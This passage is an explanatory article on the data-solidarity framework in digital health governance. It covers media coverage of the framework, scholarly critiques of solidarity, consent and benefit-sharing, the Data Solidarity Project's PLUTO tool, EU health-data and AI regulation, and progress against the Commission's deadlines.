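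*The Lancet* also published a comment with the report, which probably came from inside the Commission too. *For future digital health governance, consider the youth*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarised a *Lancet* article of the same date about the Commission's work with 35 participants from 25 youth organisations. Brian Li Han Wong, the Commission's youth officer, wrote or co-wrote a *Lancet* article on that theme, according to Exemplars in Global Health. The participants wanted digital health policy to be based on human rights and wanted a part in making it. They also asked for a "consent culture", in which people opt in to sharing their data.

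The trade press mostly restated the recommendations. Jercich, in *Commission urges 'data solidarity' to balance public health, individual rights*, listed them for Healthcare IT News and quoted the editorial. Future Care Capital's *A radical rethink is required on digital health technologies, report argues* (2021) set out the deadlines. Neither article quoted anyone who disagreed. Clinical Services Journal's *Calls for new approach to digital health* closely followed the wording of the press release.

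That press release, the Global Health Centre's *Our future health depends on radical change in approach to digital technologies* (2021), came from the Geneva institute that hosted the Commission's secretariat. All six people it quoted were members of the Commission. A day after the report came out, one of them, Dykki Settle, said the Commission's work was "already having an impact". Settle and another commissioner, Nanjira Sambuli, co-chaired Transform Health, a coalition that campaigns on digital health. In *A reflection on the GHF2030 Report*, the coalition backed the report and urged governments to agree on global standards for health data, based on principles such as its own.

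### Solidarity and justice

Few scholars have criticised data solidarity directly. Most of the relevant objections come from work on solidarity, consent or health data in general, some of which predates the proposal by Prainsack's group.

Braun and Hummel (2022) used the term "data solidarity" in *Data justice and data solidarity* eight months before Prainsack's group used it in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and they gave it a different meaning. For them, it is a commitment to remedy injustices that people experience through the use of data. They argued that guidelines on AI ethics tend to reduce justice to fairness. An algorithm can apply the same rules to everyone and still leave some groups without a say in those rules. Braun and Hummel preferred Linnet Taylor's broader theory, which also covers whether people are visible in data and whether they can choose to stay out of it. But they thought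 even a good theory would change little unless some people took up the claims of others.

Braun and Hummel used lending as an example. A borrower whose application fails may blame bad luck. If she compares notes with people like her and finds that lenders turned them down too, she has reason to suspect discrimination. Solidarity can therefore help people detect an injustice as well as fight it. But better data may not be enough. Braun and Hummel pointed out that the figures clearly showed how badly COVID-19 had hit Black and Indigenous communities in North America, yet officials often allocated vaccines without taking such disadvantages into account.

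Braun and Hummel also warned that solidarity can make injustice worse. People might use a contact-tracing app to protect their neighbours, and the police might then use the data to investigate protesters, which was briefly a concern during the Black Lives Matter demonstrations of 2020. People can also feel solidarity with those already privileged. Braun and Hummel concluded that solidarity must meet standards of justice.

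Prainsack and colleagues cited this article in their 2022 comment and wrote that data solidarity "complements and helps to realise justice". This short reply doesn't settle whose interests come first when two groups want different things. Prainsack's definition of public value goes further. In slides for Poland's data protection authority, she quotes a passage from her work with Buyx that gives more weight to benefits for underprivileged groups, because they start from a lower baseline. The same definition rules out significant "undue" harm to anyone. This would probably exclude the use of tracing data against peaceful protesters, but only because most people would already call that harm undue. In harder cases, measuring public value first requires a theory of justice, which is close to what Braun and Hummel argued.

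### Pressure to share, and consent

Governments can also use appeals to solidarity to get data from people who receive little in return. In *A solidarity paradox*, Snell, Tarkkala and Tupasela (2021) examined the Finnish reform that created Findata and made health and welfare records easier to reuse. Nordic governments built up these records while introducing universal health care, so people who gave data could expect care in return. Now governments also hope the records will attract international business. Snell and colleagues call this a paradox because companies need the data that the welfare state collected, but the pursuit of private profit weakens people's reasons for providing it.

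They use "solidarization" for the way authorities expect citizens to support data gathering in the name of solidarity, even when the benefits are vague. They also ask who belongs to the public. Welfare states have traditionally shared costs and support within one nation, but the data economy is global. A Finnish patient's records could help a foreign company develop a drug that Finland then has to buy at full price.

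Snell and colleagues discussed Prainsack and Buyx's definition of solidarity but not the Commission's report. Prainsack has since, in effect, answered them. In a talk that the University of Cape Town described in 2025, she distinguished data solidarity from data sharing, partly to prevent the "moral blackmail" of people who would rather not share. In her view, the decision to share depends on the public value of the use, and solidarity may even require people to withhold data from companies that exploit marginalised groups. Her third pillar would also entitle the public to some of the profits.

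This answers the paradox in principle, though a government can still use the word "solidarity" and leave out the profit-sharing. Other scholars also still use the word differently. *Health data sovereignty*, a paper from August 2026, treats solidarity as a reason to share health data altruistically when the recipient has nothing to offer in return.

*The Social Contract for Health and Wellness Data Sharing* (2023) offers the strongest defence of consent, though it was not a response to Prainsack. It argues that some opponents of consent underestimate people's wish and ability to take part in decisions. It accepts that many people might refuse if refusing were easy, and that this would bias the data. If older patients opted out of a diabetes study more often than younger ones, for example, researchers would know less about the people most likely to have the disease. The paper proposes keeping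 a standard form of consent while measuring the bias and explaining the benefits to the groups that refused.

Prainsack also wants to keep consent, so the disagreement concerns only uses with high public value and low risk, which the white paper would make easier. In a 2025 interview with ICT&health, *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?*, she said that a system based on solidarity would not leave the whole responsibility with individuals who opt in or out. Organisations would have to show that their use of data serves the public, and bodies that include citizens' representatives would monitor them. A defender of consent could accept all of this and still want the hospital to ask each patient first, as the young people who asked the Commission for a consent culture apparently would.

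### Companies and poorer countries

The bioethicist Nchangwi Munung made the most direct challenge when she responded to Prainsack's talk in Cape Town, questioning whether the profit-sharing pillar could work in African countries whose governments have little power over large companies. Her example was genetic testing that Investec, a financial company, and Mediclinic, a private hospital group, offer to clients in South Africa. The companies gain genetic data in a region where a shortage of such data holds back research. Munung argued that sharing it responsibly with local scientists could count as solidarity.

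Munung suggested starting with corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary commitments by companies, but didn't present it as a substitute for stronger rules. Prainsack had rejected corporate social responsibility as a form of benefit-sharing because she thinks companies owe the public a return as a matter of justice. The University of Cape Town blog post saw merit on both sides, but warned of "solidarity-washing" if companies decide what counts as a benefit and which communities receive it.

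Munung's point about feasibility is hard to dismiss, since a tax on data profits needs a government that can collect it. Voluntary sharing could help researchers in the meantime, but a company can stop whenever sharing becomes inconvenient. A public hospital might do better by requiring access to research data in any partnership with a testing company, which would need a firm contract but no new tax.

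Others question whether companies would cooperate even in rich countries. Participants in the workshop behind *Ethical and social implications of public–private partnerships*, a 2024 paper on genomic and other health data, questioned whether anyone could get companies to contribute to the public benefit if they might lose their competitive edge by doing so. They raised this doubt mainly about a rights-based approach, one of the alternatives to solidarity they discussed, but to some degree about the other approaches too. Nobody appears to have published a detailed objection to the proposed tax on data use. The most specific criticism is still the one in the white paper itself, that companies can move data across borders.

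Several researchers have used the framework approvingly. *Consumer health technology data in the German healthcare system* (2025) used the three pillars to interpret stakeholders' views and found that the first, supporting valuable uses, depends heavily on access. Data collection was widespread, but Germany had no common infrastructure for reuse, and the national electronic patient record was slow to arrive. The paper linked harm mitigation specifically to uses with high value and high risk, whereas Prainsack's group wants it for every type of use.

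*Patients' knowledge, preferences, and perspectives about data protection and data control* (2024) described data solidarity as a possible way to reconcile individual and collective control, but called on researchers to evaluate collective tools more critically. In June 2026, *Solidarity or Segregation?* extended the framework to consumer AI. It examined ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, and recommended PLUTO as a practical way to assess what AI companies do with health data. The paper raised the concern that such companies gather personal health data centrally and leave users to interpret the answers.

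### The Data Solidarity Project

Prainsack and Kickbusch continued the work themselves. Kickbusch directs the Digital Transformations for Health Lab (DTH-Lab) in Geneva, which the Commission had proposed as a way to carry out its recommendations. The lab runs the Data Solidarity Project with the University of Vienna.

In September 2024 the two published an opinion article in the medical journal *The BMJ*, "A new public health approach to data", on data solidarity and the public value of data use. They also published a glossary that, according to the University of Vienna's *New publication* (2024), covers related concepts that people may confuse with data solidarity. The glossary is useful because the term has acquired many meanings.

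A year later, DTH-Lab published a 51-page practical guide, *Putting data solidarity into practice* (2025), by Connor Hogan, Prainsack, Magdalena Eitenberger and M. Auer. Kickbusch, Prainsack and Eitenberger launched it on October 3, 2025 at the European Health Forum Gastein, a health policy conference in Austria, according to the University of Vienna's *Data Solidarity Implementation Guide launched at European Health Forum Gastein 2025* (2025). The guide has separate strategies for local policymakers, national governments, businesses and civil society organisations. It introduces PLUTO and discusses harm mitigation bodies and benefit-sharing agreements, according to the University of Vienna's *New publication* (2025).

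No organisation appears to have said publicly that it changed a decision because of the guide or PLUTO. The University of Vienna's list of project resources contains publications, videos and an infographic, but no case studies of adoption. Prainsack's slides for the Polish authority include an example of improvements "following a PLUTO assessment" but don't name the organisation, so the example may be hypothetical. Talks to official bodies show interest, but a named project that changed after an assessment would be better evidence of the tool's effect. For instance, the transport company could publish its first PLUTO score, its promise not to use location data to set fares, and its fares a year later.

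### European law

The European Health Data Space is the European Union's system for sharing health data for patient treatment and for "secondary" uses such as research. Prainsack told ICT&health in April 2025 that it had good features but contained "very little" on how companies would share their commercial benefits with people and communities.

She was largely right about the regulation, which came into force in March 2025. Authorities may charge companies for access to data, but the fees must be in proportion to the cost of providing it, so they can't be used as a levy on profits. Companies and other users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, which gives the public some knowledge in return, but the regulation doesn't give a health service any share of the income if its records help a company develop a profitable drug.

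The regulation is closer to data solidarity in how it deals with harm. It bans some secondary uses of health data, including advertising and decisions to raise a person's insurance premium. As the white paper recommended, these rules govern how data is used, although they apply only to health data, a category the law had already singled out. Secondary use doesn't require patients to opt in, but they can opt out.

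Prainsack's first recommendation for a future revision was to assess the public value of every secondary use, and she suggested using PLUTO. She also proposed licence fees or access levies that would pay into "solidarity funds" for public health or digital literacy. The levies would fill the gap she identified. The assessments could lengthen waits, which her group had already criticised at Findata, because they would add a step to every application. A short first check, with a full assessment only for doubtful cases, might limit the delay.

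She and Forgó had made a related criticism of the EU's AI Act in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* article, "New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit". The Act mainly sorts AI systems by risk (the columns in the white paper's table), not by public value (the rows). Two equally risky systems can therefore face the same duties even if one helps doctors find cancer early and the other only helps an employer screen applicants more cheaply.

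The criticism is broadly fair, though the Act does consider benefit in places. For example, it lets developers reuse personal data in supervised test environments for certain purposes in the public interest, including public health. A general benefit test would also have drawbacks, because regulators would have to decide whether society needs a system as well as whether it is safe, and many people would not want them to judge need.

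### The 2023 and 2025 deadlines

No official body appears to have checked whether governments met the Commission's deadlines. The evidence suggests that they missed the 2023 deadline for agreeing on a taxonomy of health data, global rules for sharing it and common technical standards. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and they left the terms for sharing pathogen samples and genetic sequences to an annex that they still had to negotiate. Even EU countries, which share a legislature, didn't pass their own rules on health data until 2025, and most of the provisions on secondary use don't apply until 2029.

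The 2025 deadlines are harder to judge. Some governments have acted on parts of the agenda. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and Australia barred children under 16 from major social media platforms in December 2025. Both laws protect children online, as the commissioners wanted, but neither is a national strategy on health and digital rights, and neither government presented its law as a response to the report.

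The commission also called on governments to improve their digital health strategies by 2025. *Political determinants of digital health*, published that year, gives one reason to doubt that they all did. It describes the existing tools for writing such strategies as insufficient because they concentrate on the health and technology sectors and neglect the wider political and social setting. The commissioners had made much the same complaint in 2021.

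Evidence on young people is also discouraging. In March 2023 Wong and two other youth representatives of the Commission praised its work in an article on its website, *Building a Healthier and More Inclusive Future*, but wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before young people had a meaningful say in decisions about their health. *Youth engagement in digital public health*, from October 2026, cites figures on youth delegates to the World Health Assembly, where the World Health Organization's 194 member states meet. Their number rose from nine in 2022 to 13 in 2023, but 11 of the 13 countries represented had high incomes. The paper's evidence on national digital health strategies comes from the review by Holly and colleagues, who did their research in 2020. Repeating that review in the same ten countries would show whether the strategies now mention children.
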